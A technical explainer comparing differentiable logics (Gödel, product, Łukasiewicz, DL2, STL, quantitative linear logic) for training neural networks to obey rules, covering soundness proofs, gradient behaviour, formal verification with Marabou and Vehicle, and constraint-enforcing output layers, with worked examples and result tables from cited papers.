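Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) used a proof assistant in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* to check which differentiable logics are sound. As in DL2, the formulas contain comparisons between numbers, so each formula also has an ordinary truth value. The paper calls a logic sound if every formula with the value for "true" is true in two-valued logic and every formula with the value for "false" is false.

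In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be fully true even though it is false in two-valued logic. On a scale that gives the false statement "1 = 2" degree 2/3, the statement "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" has degree min(1, 2/3 + 2/3) = 1.

Affeldt and colleagues (2026) studied seven logics and proved a different kind of soundness, which concerns proof systems. In the simplest case, if a proof system derives B from A, then B is always at least as true as A. The table shows both results. Yager logic is a family that includes Łukasiewicz logic. STL, named after signal temporal logic, uses positive numbers for "true" and negative numbers for "false". Its limiting version, STL∞, uses minimum and maximum.

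| Logic | Sound stand-in (2024) | Sound proof system (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes |
| Yager | No | Unknown |
| DL2 | Yes, without negation | Yes |
| STL | Yes, without negation | None proposed |
| STL∞ | Not covered | Yes, without negation |

The word "sound" can mislead someone choosing Łukasiewicz logic. It means that the proof system never derives a conclusion less true than its premises, but a premise can be fully true in Łukasiewicz logic and false in two-valued logic.

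The two columns also use slightly different connectives. The 2024 results for Gödel and product logic use 1−x for "not", while the 2026 paper defines "not A" as "if A then 0". Affeldt and colleagues left to future work whether the revised logics are sound substitutes, because adding comparisons to a fuzzy logic can change the answer.

Checking the proofs by computer exposed several mistakes. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), an earlier pen-and-paper study by members of the same group, argued by analogy with other fuzzy logics that Yager logic was sound. It also assumed that its formulas for comparing numbers always gave results between 0 and 1. The proof assistant required a proof of this, and attempting one revealed errors in the formulas. A published proof that STL satisfies shadow-lifting, the property that improving any one part of a conjunction improves the whole, had left out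 one of the two main cases.

STL also needed a new definition of soundness. The 2023 study had judged it unsound because its inventors never specified a value for "true". Affeldt and colleagues solved this by counting every value of 0 or more as true, but then had to exclude negation. STL computes "not" by changing the sign, so "3 = 3" and "not (3 = 3)" both have the value 0 and would both count as true.

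### What rounding guarantees for many rules at once

Łukasiewicz logic gives a guarantee for a collection of rules, although it can't guarantee that any single rule still holds after rounding. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) derives this guarantee from a link with maximum satisfiability, the problem of finding the two-valued assignment that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied clauses. No efficient method is known for finding the best assignment.

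The problem becomes much easier if the statements can take any degree of truth and each clause scores its weight times its Łukasiewicz degree. Linear programming can then find the best degrees, and for such clauses, prediction in probabilistic soft logic solves the same problem. To return to two-valued logic, one can make each statement true at random, with a probability equal to its degree. In 1994, Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved that this method satisfies clauses with, on average, at least 63.2% of the greatest possible total weight.

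If a clause has k parts, each with degree 1/k, it is fully true before rounding but becomes false if every part is rounded to false. The probability of this is (1−1/k)ᵏ, which is 0.25 for two parts and 0.30 for three, and approaches 0.368 as k grows. The clause therefore holds after rounding with a probability of at least 0.632.

Moving the probabilities towards ½, so that a statement with degree y becomes true with probability ¼ + ½y, raises the guarantee to 75%. To remove the randomness, one can fix the statements one at a time, each time choosing the truth value with the higher expected weight. The resulting assignment satisfies at least 75% of the greatest possible weight.

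The four contradictory clauses, each of weight 1, have a Łukasiewicz score of 4. Any two-valued assignment satisfies exactly three of them, so rounding gives the best possible result, although the score before rounding was too high by 1.

A guarantee about total weight does little to protect rules that must never fail. Suppose a hospital has 100 equally weighted rules that can all hold at once. The method guarantees that at least 75 will hold, but the penicillin rule could be among the other 25. An engineer can protect it by giving it more than a quarter of the total weight, because any assignment that broke it would then satisfy less than 75% of the weight. This works for at most three rules, and only if all the rules can hold together.

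### An average of 0.96

Developers often report how well a system satisfies a rule by averaging the rule's degree of truth over a dataset. Suppose the average for "if A then B" is 0.96. The number of cases that break the rule once the values of A and B are rounded to 0 or 1 depends on which connectives the logic uses.

A case breaks the rule if A rounds to true and B rounds to false. With minimum and maximum, "not A or B" is then at most 0.5, so each such case falls short of 1 by at least 0.5. If the average is at least 0.96, at most 8% of the cases can break the rule. The same calculation for the other connectives gives much weaker limits.

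| Connectives | Highest degree of a case that breaks the rule | Largest possible share of such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.5 | 8% |
| Product | 0.75 | 16% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 100% |

In Łukasiewicz logic, the rule "if A then B" can have a high degree of truth even when every case breaks the two-valued rule. If A is 0.52 and B is 0.48 throughout the dataset, the rule has degree 0.96 in each case, but A rounds to true and B to false.

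Even when all the degrees are exactly 0 or 1, so that the choice of connectives makes no difference, the average can be high while the rule fails in the cases that matter. Suppose 400 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are allergic to penicillin, and its system prescribes penicillin to all 400. The rule "if a patient is allergic to penicillin, the system does not prescribe it" is completely false for these patients and fully true for the other 9,600, for whom its if-part is false. Its average degree of truth is 0.96 over all patients but 0 over the allergic ones.

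## Which connectives can be trained by gradient descent, and what do they give up?

Minimum and maximum are the safest connectives for rounding, but they make training harder. Gradient descent adjusts a network according to slopes, which measure how much a formula's degree changes when one of its parts changes slightly. If the slope for a part is 0, training doesn't correct that part, however wrong it is. The minimum has slope 0 for every part except the lowest.

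### Slopes at one point

Suppose a network gives A the degree 0.6 and B the degree 0.3. The table shows each formula's degree and its slopes for A and B, using the strong "and" and the residuum. A slope of 1 for B means that raising B by 0.01 raises the formula's degree by 0.01.

| Logic | A and B | Slopes for A, B | If A then B | Slopes for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.7 | −1, 1 |
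| Gödel | 0.3 | 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0, 1 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.83, 1.67 |

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined the slopes of a large collection of connectives. The Łukasiewicz "and" has the value 0 whenever its two inputs add up to less than 1, so it gives no signal for half of all possible pairs. The product "and" gives a signal to both parts, but the slope for A is the degree of B. If both are 0.1, both slopes are only 0.1, although the conjunction is almost completely false and needs a large correction.

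The three versions of "if-then" are all flat when A is at most B, because the formula is then fully true. If A is 0.499 and B is 0.5, the rule provides no gradient, even though neither value is close to true or false. Reading "if A then B" as "not A or B" with product connectives removes this flat region. At the point in the table, that version has a slope of −0.7 in A and 0.6 in B.

Training can also get stuck when slopes are large. An example is "(A or B) and (not A or C)", with minimum for "and" and maximum for "or", starting from A = 0.4, B = 0.2 and C = 0.1. The first bracket has the lower value, and A is the larger of its two terms, so training raises A. Once A passes 0.5, the second bracket becomes the lower one, and training lowers A again. A hovers around 0.5 while B and C never change, although A = 0 and B = 1 would make the formula fully true. Gradient search solved this formula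 from 88.8% of random starting points. For the similar formula "(A and B) or (C and not A)", minimum and maximum always led to a solution, whereas the Łukasiewicz connectives did so from about 83.5% of starting points.

### Rules about a whole dataset

A rule about a dataset joins many statements, and the Łukasiewicz "and" of many statements almost never gives a gradient. For n statements, its value is above 0 only if their average degree of truth is above (n−1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten statements and 0.99 for a hundred, so the network must already be nearly right before the rule can help correct it. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that only 1 in n! of all combinations of degrees meets this condition, which is half for two statements, one in 120 for five, and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

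Probabilistic soft logic uses Łukasiewicz connectives without this problem because it adds up the shortfalls of separate rules and never cuts off the total. Van Krieken and colleagues similarly derive the averaging version of "for all" in logic tensor networks by taking a family of connectives that includes the Łukasiewicz "and", removing the cut-off, and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. A plain average of n instances has slope 1/n with respect to each one, so logic tensor networks can learn from every instance, but the same averaging makes them unreliable at deduction.

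The product "and" has a different problem when it joins many statements. The slope for each statement is the product of the other statements' degrees, so with ten statements at 0.5 it is about 0.002, and with a hundred it is about 10⁻³⁰. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because it turns the product into a sum, and the slope for a statement of degree x becomes 1/x. At 0.5 that is 2, whatever the other degrees are. The logarithm doesn't change which degrees are best, and its negative is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use for ordinary labels. But it can only be applied to a whole formula, because its values don't stay between 0 and 1, as the inputs to another connective must.

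The minimum passes gradient only to the instance that satisfies the rule least. If the rule is "all ravens are black" and one raven has been painted red, training pushes the network to classify that bird as black or as not a raven.

### Raising the then-part or lowering the if-part

If a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training on the rule "all ravens are black" can raise its score for "black", as in modus ponens, or lower its score for "raven", as in modus tollens. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering the "raven" score is more often correct, because most things are neither ravens nor black.

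The choice of implication determines how training corrects the network. With the Gödel residuum, training never lowers the if-part of a rule. Given the rule "ravens are black", if "raven" is 0.1 and "black" is 0, training raises "black", even though the network scored the object as unlikely to be a raven. With the Łukasiewicz implication, training always lowers the if-part and raises the then-part by equal amounts, as if both values were wrong.

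With the product version of "not A or B", the slope for raising B is the degree of A, and the slope for lowering A is 1 minus the degree of B. These slopes seem reasonable for a single object but cause trouble when the if-part is false for most objects. Suppose a dataset contains one raven and 99 other objects, and the network assigns "black" a degree of 0.3 for every object.

| | "Raven" | Degree of the rule | Slope for raising "black" | Slope for lowering "raven" |
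|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raven | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Each other object | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum over all 100 | | | 10.8 | 70 |

Overall, the rule pushes "raven" down about 6.5 times as hard as it pushes "black" up, and nearly all of the downward push comes from objects that already satisfy the rule well. Since all the objects share the same weights, the network may learn to stop recognising ravens, which also makes the rule true. A high average degree would hide this, as it hid the failures for patients allergic to penicillin.

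van Krieken and colleagues proposed "sigmoidal implications" to reduce the imbalance. These pass the degree of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, and rescale the result. The curve multiplies both slopes for an object by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance for that object. But it weakens the signal from objects that already satisfy the rule. If the curve is 1/(1 + exp(−9(d−0.5))), where d is the degree of the rule, its slope at 0.37 is about nine times its slope at 0.93. In the raven example, the ratio between the two total pushes falls from 6.5 to about 4.2, which is an improvement but not a cure.

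Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) found in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* that sigmoidal implications outperformed the others they tried in a semi-supervised experiment, where a network learns from both labelled and unlabelled examples. In a longer study, they found that the biggest gains over training on labels alone required unusual mixtures of connectives that "no longer satisfy the usual logical laws". An engineer who trains with such a mixture therefore can't assume that a proof system for any standard logic describes what the network has learned.

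### Three properties that no "and" can combine

Some of this conflict between logic and training is unavoidable. Three properties seem desirable in an "and":

- It is idempotent, so "A and A" has the same value as A and stating a rule twice changes nothing.
- It is associative, so the grouping of a long conjunction doesn't matter.
- It is shadow-lifting, so improving any one part improves the whole.

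*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) showed that no "and" on the real numbers has all three properties. The proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the value strictly increases with each part. Let f(x, y) be the value of "and", and let c = f(1, 2).

1. By associativity, f(1, c) = f(1, f(1, 2)) = f(f(1, 1), 2).
2. By idempotence, f(1, 1) = 1, so f(1, c) = f(1, 2).
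3. Since f strictly increases with its second input, c must be 2.
4. The same argument from the other side gives f(c, 2) = f(1, f(2, 2)) = f(1, 2), so c must be 1, which is a contradiction.

Nothing in the proof depends on the numbers 1 and 2, so the same contradiction arises for truth degrees such as 0.3 and 0.6.

Varnai and Dimarogonas use a weaker definition, which requires a positive slope only where all the parts are equal and not 0. In their example, if "and" is smooth, idempotent and unaffected by order, each of three equal parts has slope 1/3. The conjunction of 1, 1 and 1.03 should then be about 1.01, and that of 1, 1.03 and 1.03 about 1.02. But associativity and idempotence let us merge the repeated values, which turns both into the conjunction of 1 and 1.03, so the two should be equal.

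Every system therefore has to give up at least one property.

| "And" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes, for degrees above 0 |
| DL2 (sum of losses) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain average | Yes | No | Yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | Yes | No | Yes, where the parts are equal and not 0 |

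Varnai and Dimarogonas designed their conjunction for signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how a system such as a robot should behave over time. It is a weighted average that gives the lowest input the most weight, and a parameter ν controls how much more weight that input gets. With ν = 3, the conjunction of 1 and 2 is (1 + 2·exp(−3)) / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 1.05.

They gave up associativity deliberately, but their other requirements also made the conjunction non-monotonic. When the first part is false and stays at −1, raising the second part from −1 to −0.5 raises the conjunction from −1 to −0.93. Raising the second part further, to 0 and then to 1, lowers the conjunction to −0.97 and then −0.998. Past a certain point, training would therefore lower the second part to raise the conjunction.

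Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated a robot that had to keep visiting two regions, and ran each setting 25 times. With the new "and", the robot met the requirement 20–25% faster than with the minimum. Without guidance towards a good route, however, it found a feasible one in only 60% of runs, compared with 84% with the minimum. The learning method compared randomly varied controllers instead of following gradients, so these results are only indirect evidence about gradient descent.

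### Quantitative linear logic

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) keeps associativity and shadow-lifting and gives up exact idempotence. Its logic builds on Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic (1987), which treats premises as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard.

Its truth values can be any real number, and a lower value means "truer", as with a loss. A comparison such as "s is at most t" has the value s−t and holds when that value is 0 or less. If A and B have the values a and b, the connectives are as follows.

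| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | −a |
| A and B (linear) | a + b |
| A and B (soft) | (1/p) · ln(exp(pa) + exp(pb)) |
| A or B (soft) | −(1/p) · ln(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) |
| if A then B | b − a |

The soft "and" is log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. It replaces the maximum rather than the minimum because higher values mean less true here. As the "hardness" parameter p grows, the soft "and" approaches the maximum and the soft "or" approaches the minimum.

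Suppose A holds with a value of −0.6 and B fails with a value of 0.5.

| Version of "and" | Value of "A and B" | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft, p = 1 | 0.787 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Soft, p = 5 | 0.501 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Maximum (infinite p) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With the linear "and", A's surplus offsets B's failure, so the value is below 0 although B is false. Flinkow and colleagues therefore train with the soft version, which sends most of the gradient to the part that fails. Both parts always have a positive slope, but at p = 5 the slope for A is already tiny. The hardness set by p also depends on the scale of a and b, because doubling both changes the slopes exactly as doubling p does. A value of p that works for one network may therefore be much too hard for another whose outputs are larger.

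Combining A with itself gives a + (ln 2)/p. The error is about 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5, and it approaches 0 as p grows. It is the same for every a, so duplicating a rule that stands alone doesn't change its slopes. Duplicates do change the slopes when other rules are present. If A and B have equal values, each has a slope of 1/2 in "A and B", but the slope for A rises to 2/3 in "A and A and B".

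Quantitative linear logic also helps training because its gradient doesn't vanish when a rule holds. In DL2, the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so a search for nearby violations that starts there has no direction to follow. In quantitative linear logic, the value keeps changing below 0 and can guide the search towards a violation. Its scale also suits the rest of the training loss, which usually consists of additive quantities such as cross-entropy. In tests with a verification tool, networks trained with this logic obeyed their rules more often than those trained with its competitors.

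### Soundness in the limit

Flinkow and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for infinite p, where the soft connectives become maximum and minimum, showing that a formula is true exactly when its value is 0 or less. This holds for "and" because the maximum of two values is at most 0 exactly when both are, and for "or" because the minimum is at most 0 exactly when at least one is.

The meaning of "true" in this theorem differs from two-valued logic in two ways. First, if A has the value 0, both A and "not A" count as true, as they would in STL. Second, "if A then B" is true when B's value is at most A's, so it compares how strongly the two statements hold. If A is −2 and B is −1, both are true, but "if A then B" has the value 1 and is false. This is useful for comparing numbers, but an ordinary conditional can be written as "not A or B" instead.

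At finite p, the soft "and" is never below the maximum of its inputs, so it can make a true statement look false but not a false one look true. The soft "or" is never above the minimum of its inputs, so it can make a false statement look true. For example, if A and B both fail with a value of 0.1, "A or B" has the value −0.04 at p = 5, which looks like success.

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven any bounds relating the loss at test time to whether the rule holds. Their definitions do imply a simple bound for a single known input. Each soft "and" or "or" differs from the maximum or minimum by at most (ln 2)/p, and the total error is at most the sum of these differences. A formula with three soft connectives at p = 5 is therefore true at that input if its value is below −0.42. Like DL2's theorem, this bound covers only inputs that someone has checked.

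In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object to results like DL2's zero-loss theorem because, in practice, a loss is never exactly 0. In their proof system, each proof has a numerical strength, and a formula's provability is the highest strength of any of its proofs, much like Pavelka's provability degree. They take the network's outputs at one input as axioms and prove that, at every p, a rule's provability is exp(−loss). In the example with A at −0.6 and B at 0.5, "A and B" has a provability of 0.46 at p = 1 and 0.61 at p = 5.

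The theorem gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, which is why reducing the loss counts as progress. But the theorem doesn't show whether the two-valued rule holds. Capucci and colleagues call a formula provable in the yes-or-no sense if its provability is above 0, but exp(−loss) is above 0 for any finite loss, however badly the network breaks the rule. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0, matches ordinary linear logic only at infinite p. The proof system also has no quantifiers over continuous ranges, so the theorem doesn't cover rules about "every image within this distance of the example".

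## How can one show that a trained network obeys its rules?

A low training loss shows only that a network does well on the inputs someone has tried. An attack can provide stronger evidence by searching for an input that breaks a rule, and a verification tool can prove that a region of the input space contains no such input. An engineer can also add an output layer that prevents any prediction from breaking the rule.

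A network that withstands most attacks can still fail formal verification. In experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, some networks resisted more than 92% of attacks, yet a verification tool found violations near almost every test image it checked.

### Searching for a violation

Rules about images usually cover a region around each test image. This region contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε, and a typical rule requires the network to give all of these images the right label.

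An attack by projected gradient descent starts inside the region and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss for the rule. If a step leaves the region, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside. As with the counterexample searches in logic tensor networks, any violation it finds proves that the network breaks the rule, but finding none does little to show that the network obeys it.

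### Proving a rule for a whole region

The verification tool Marabou (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024) combines the network, a region of inputs and the negation of the rule into one set of constraints. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the rule holds throughout the region.

The method works best for networks of ReLU neurons, which output 0 if their input is negative and the input itself otherwise. Both cases are linear, so a program can go through them with linear programming, as SoCRAtic does for Łukasiewicz logic. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so Marabou first calculates bounds on every neuron, which often rule out one of its two cases.

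Take a tiny network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x−0.3)
- h₂ = max(0, x−0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the rule is that y is at least 0.05 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. Negate the rule, so that a counterexample must have y < 0.05.
2. Calculate bounds. Since x is at least 0.4, h₁ is always x−0.3 and lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The other neuron, h₂, lies between 0 and 0.1, and both of its cases remain possible. These bounds only show that y is at least 0, which isn't enough.
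3. Split on h₂. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and y = x−0.3, which is at least 0.1. If x is above 0.5, y = (x−0.3) − (x−0.5) = 0.2.
4. Neither case allows y < 0.05, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

If the rule had required y to be at least 0.15, the first case would have produced the counterexample x = 0.4, where y is 0.1.

For networks with piecewise linear neurons, this procedure is sound and complete, so given enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Marabou can also produce a certificate of its proof. For each case, the certificate shows how to combine the constraints into an impossible one, such as 0.1 ≤ y < 0.05, and a separate program can check the arithmetic. In the 2024 version, this option worked with only some of Marabou's features.

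### One specification for training and proof

An engineer who writes a training loss and a verification query separately may accidentally encode two different rules. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language in which the engineer writes the rule once. Vehicle translates it into a loss, using DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics, and into queries for the verifier Marabou. One of the fuzzy logics, Łukasiewicz logic, can count a rule as fully true when it is false in two-valued logic. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because Marabou checks the two-valued rule itself.

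One example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and a sensor that can be wrong by 0.25 metres. The sensor reading is therefore between −3.25 and 3.25 while the car is on the road. A neural network receives the current and previous readings and changes the car's sideways velocity. The rule requires that the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading stay between −1.25 and 1.25.

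The network takes readings rescaled by (x+4)/8, so Vehicle converts the limits on each reading to 0.09375 and 0.90625. It then creates one query for values that are too high and one for those that are too low. Marabou found no solution to either, which proves the rule for every possible pair of readings, not just those near test examples. Daggitt and colleagues then used the proof assistant Agda to show that if the network obeys the rule and the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step, the car never leaves the road.

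Agda does not check Marabou's result, but Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so retraining the network invalidates the proof. A more serious gap is that the proof treats the network's numbers as exact, whereas a computer rounds them. Daggitt and colleagues note that this mismatch can make verification tools unsound and that handling it is an open problem.

### How often trained networks pass

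Flinkow and colleagues used Vehicle and Marabou to test whether quantitative linear logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with smooth versions of maximum and minimum, produces networks that obey their rules. They tested it on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothes and shoes) and 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Their main table covers four rules.

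| Rule | What must hold throughout the region | Dataset and ε |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | The score of the correct class stays above a threshold | MNIST, 0.1; Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 |
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | For a garment, the correct class scores at least as high as every kind of footwear, and the other way round | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 |
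| Exactly one | The network predicts exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | Dice, 4/255 |

Despite its name, strong classification robustness is the weaker of the two robustness rules, because it allows another class to score higher than the correct one.

They trained each network five times from different random seeds. They attacked each network twice on the whole test set, once using the loss it was trained with and once using the loss from quantitative linear logic. They also ran Marabou on a random subset of the test set, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The next table shows the average results for classification robustness on MNIST, as percentages of test images.

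| Training | Resisted attack with its own loss | Resisted attack with quantitative linear logic | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

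The networks trained with fuzzy logics look the safest in the first column but are among the worst in the others. The value of their "if-then" is constant wherever the rule holds, so an attack that starts from a correctly classified image has no gradient to follow. Training had the same weakness because it used the same kind of search to find examples. Marabou left less than 1% of these cases undecided, so the zeros reflect violations it found rather than timeouts.

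Random testing is just as misleading. The networks trained with Gödel logic obeyed the rule on 95.3% of randomly altered images, but networks trained without any rule did so on 94.0%.

The 46.0% verified for quantitative linear logic has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five seeds, so a single trained network could do much better or worse. Another 30% of cases were undecided, so the true rate could be as high as 76%, but the attacks succeeded on about 32% of the full test set, which suggests that it is below 70%. When Flinkow and colleagues halved ε to 0.1, Marabou verified 88.2% of cases for these networks and still none for those trained with fuzzy logics.

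The other rules gave very different rates. The table shows the percentage of cases that Marabou verified, with a dash where the paper gives no result. "Not both", a fifth rule from the appendix, forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die but allows predicting neither.

| Rule | No rule in training | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | STL | Quantitative linear logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong robustness, MNIST | 2.0 | – | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
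| Strong robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | – | 15.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | 19.0 | – | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one, dice | 6.2 | 2.9–5.9 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Not both, dice | 12.4 | 11.8–12.9 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |

STL and quantitative linear logic tie on strong robustness because that rule is a single comparison, which both logics translate the same way. Every logic did poorly on the "exactly one" rule. The best rate was 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, on a test set of only 68 photographs. "Not both" is much easier because a network can satisfy it by predicting fewer faces.

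The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for the clothing/footwear rule, but its main table gives 87.2%. The appendix explains that the higher figure is for a hardness of p = 1, while the main table uses p = 5. Quoting the best of several settings can make a method look better than it is, but even 87.2%, the lowest result of the four settings tested, is far above DL2's 31.0%. The choice of hardness matters more for the "not both" rule. At a hardness of 5, STL did slightly better than quantitative linear logic, and with the best setting for each, the two are almost equal, at 82.4% and 82.9%. The claim that quantitative linear logic consistently beats every other logic is therefore too strong.

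Training with the logic slightly reduced accuracy. On the clothing/footwear task, it fell from 87.4% without a rule to 85.2% at p = 5 and 84.4% at p = 1.

These proofs cover only small regions around test images, so they don't guarantee anything about a photograph outside those regions. The networks are tiny, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

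### Output layers that cannot break a rule

Instead of checking predictions afterwards, an engineer can build the rule into the network's last layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) do this in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Their layer gives each combination of labels a probability, sets the probability to 0 for every combination that breaks the rule, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. As a formula,

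p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the probability before the correction, c is 1 if the labels y obey the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the combinations that obey it.

Suppose the rule is "if it is a cat, it is an animal", and a network assigns independent probabilities of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.4 to "animal". The correction then works as follows.

| Cat | Animal | Before | Obeys the rule? | After |
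|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.32 | yes | 0.62 |
| yes | no | 0.48 | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | yes | 0.15 |
| no | no | 0.12 | yes | 0.23 |

Before the correction, the most likely combination is a cat that is not an animal. The layer removes this combination and divides the probabilities of the others by their total, 0.52. The prediction becomes "cat and animal".

This layer can enforce any rule about the labels that can be written in propositional logic. It uses the same kind of circuit as weighted model counting. The labels need not be independent under q.

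CCN+ (Coherent by Construction Network), which Giunchiglia and colleagues published in 2024, compiles each clause into an if-then rule and corrects the outputs one at a time in a fixed order. In the example, it would raise "animal" from 0.4 to 0.8, the value for "cat", so both labels count as true. But the same clause can become "if it is not an animal, it is not a cat". CCN+ would then lower "cat" from 0.8 to 0.4, and neither label would count as true. Both corrections obey the rule, and the order determines which one the network makes.

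The order may help explain why CCN+ did poorly in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026), which compared methods on artificial tasks with random clauses about true-or-false labels. The alternatives included a solver that runs after each prediction and changes as few labels as possible to satisfy the rules, and a sequential model that predicts each label from the previous ones and is not given the rules. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of a plain network, and how often the two methods without a guarantee of satisfying the rules broke them.

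| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The sequential model learned the rules from the data so well that it had no violations in testing at four clauses per label, but nothing prevents it from violating a rule on a new input. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to this model, which would guarantee that it obeys the rules.

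### Consistent predictions can still be wrong

A layer that enforces a rule can still make the wrong correction. If the rule is that every cat is an animal, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "animal" 0.01, the semantic probabilistic layer discards the 98% of the probability that violates the rule. This leaves "cat and animal" tied with "neither". Both predictions obey the rule, but one can't tell from either that the network's original output strongly contradicted it.

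Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies to Probabilistic Circuits*. An ontology is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms fit together. In their introductory example, record labels and artists are separate classes, and only an artist can influence an artist. For the experiments, they generated an artificial ontology with ten separate classes and five relations. They trained a network on 1,000 examples to identify, from noisy data, the classes of two individuals and the relations between them.

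The table compares a plain network, semantic loss (which penalises rule violations during training), DeepProbLog and a semantic probabilistic layer on four datasets with different kinds of noise. It shows the range of results across the datasets, where each result is the average of three runs. An exact match requires every label to be right.

| Method | Consistent predictions | F1 | Exact matches |
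|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.7–30.7% | 0.28–0.69 | 6.1–30.6% |
| Semantic loss, weight 0.01 | 98.5–100% | 0.27–0.69 | 6.3–30.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.8–100% | 0.22–0.44 | 2.1–5.1% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 0.53–0.78 | 21.9–50.0% |

Semantic loss made almost every prediction consistent but hardly changed accuracy. On one dataset, all its predictions obeyed the ontology, but only 6.3% were completely right. The semantic probabilistic layer improved both consistency and accuracy, but in its best case half the predictions still contained a mistake.

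The benefit of semantic loss also disappeared when the task changed. In a second experiment, Lazzari and colleagues supplied the correct classes and had the network predict only the relations. On the first dataset, about 77% of predictions were consistent whether or not semantic loss was used, compared with 100% when the layer was used.

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern when networks had to draw the path with the lowest total weight across maps from a computer game. A plain network produced a valid path in 56.9% of cases, semantic loss raised this to 61.2%, and their layer raised it to 100%. The layer also found the exact lowest-weight path in 78.2% of cases, against 55.0% for the plain network. But it got slightly fewer individual squares right, 96.3% against 97.7%, because forcing a path to be connected can move several squares at once.

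### Which rules suit a layer and which need a proof

An output layer could solve the dice problem that no differentiable logic solved. A die has three pairs of opposite faces, so the "exactly one" rule, applied to each pair, allows only 2³ = 8 of the 64 combinations of labels. If the network always chose the higher-scoring face in each pair, it would obey the rule for every possible photograph without any verification, though it could still choose the wrong face.

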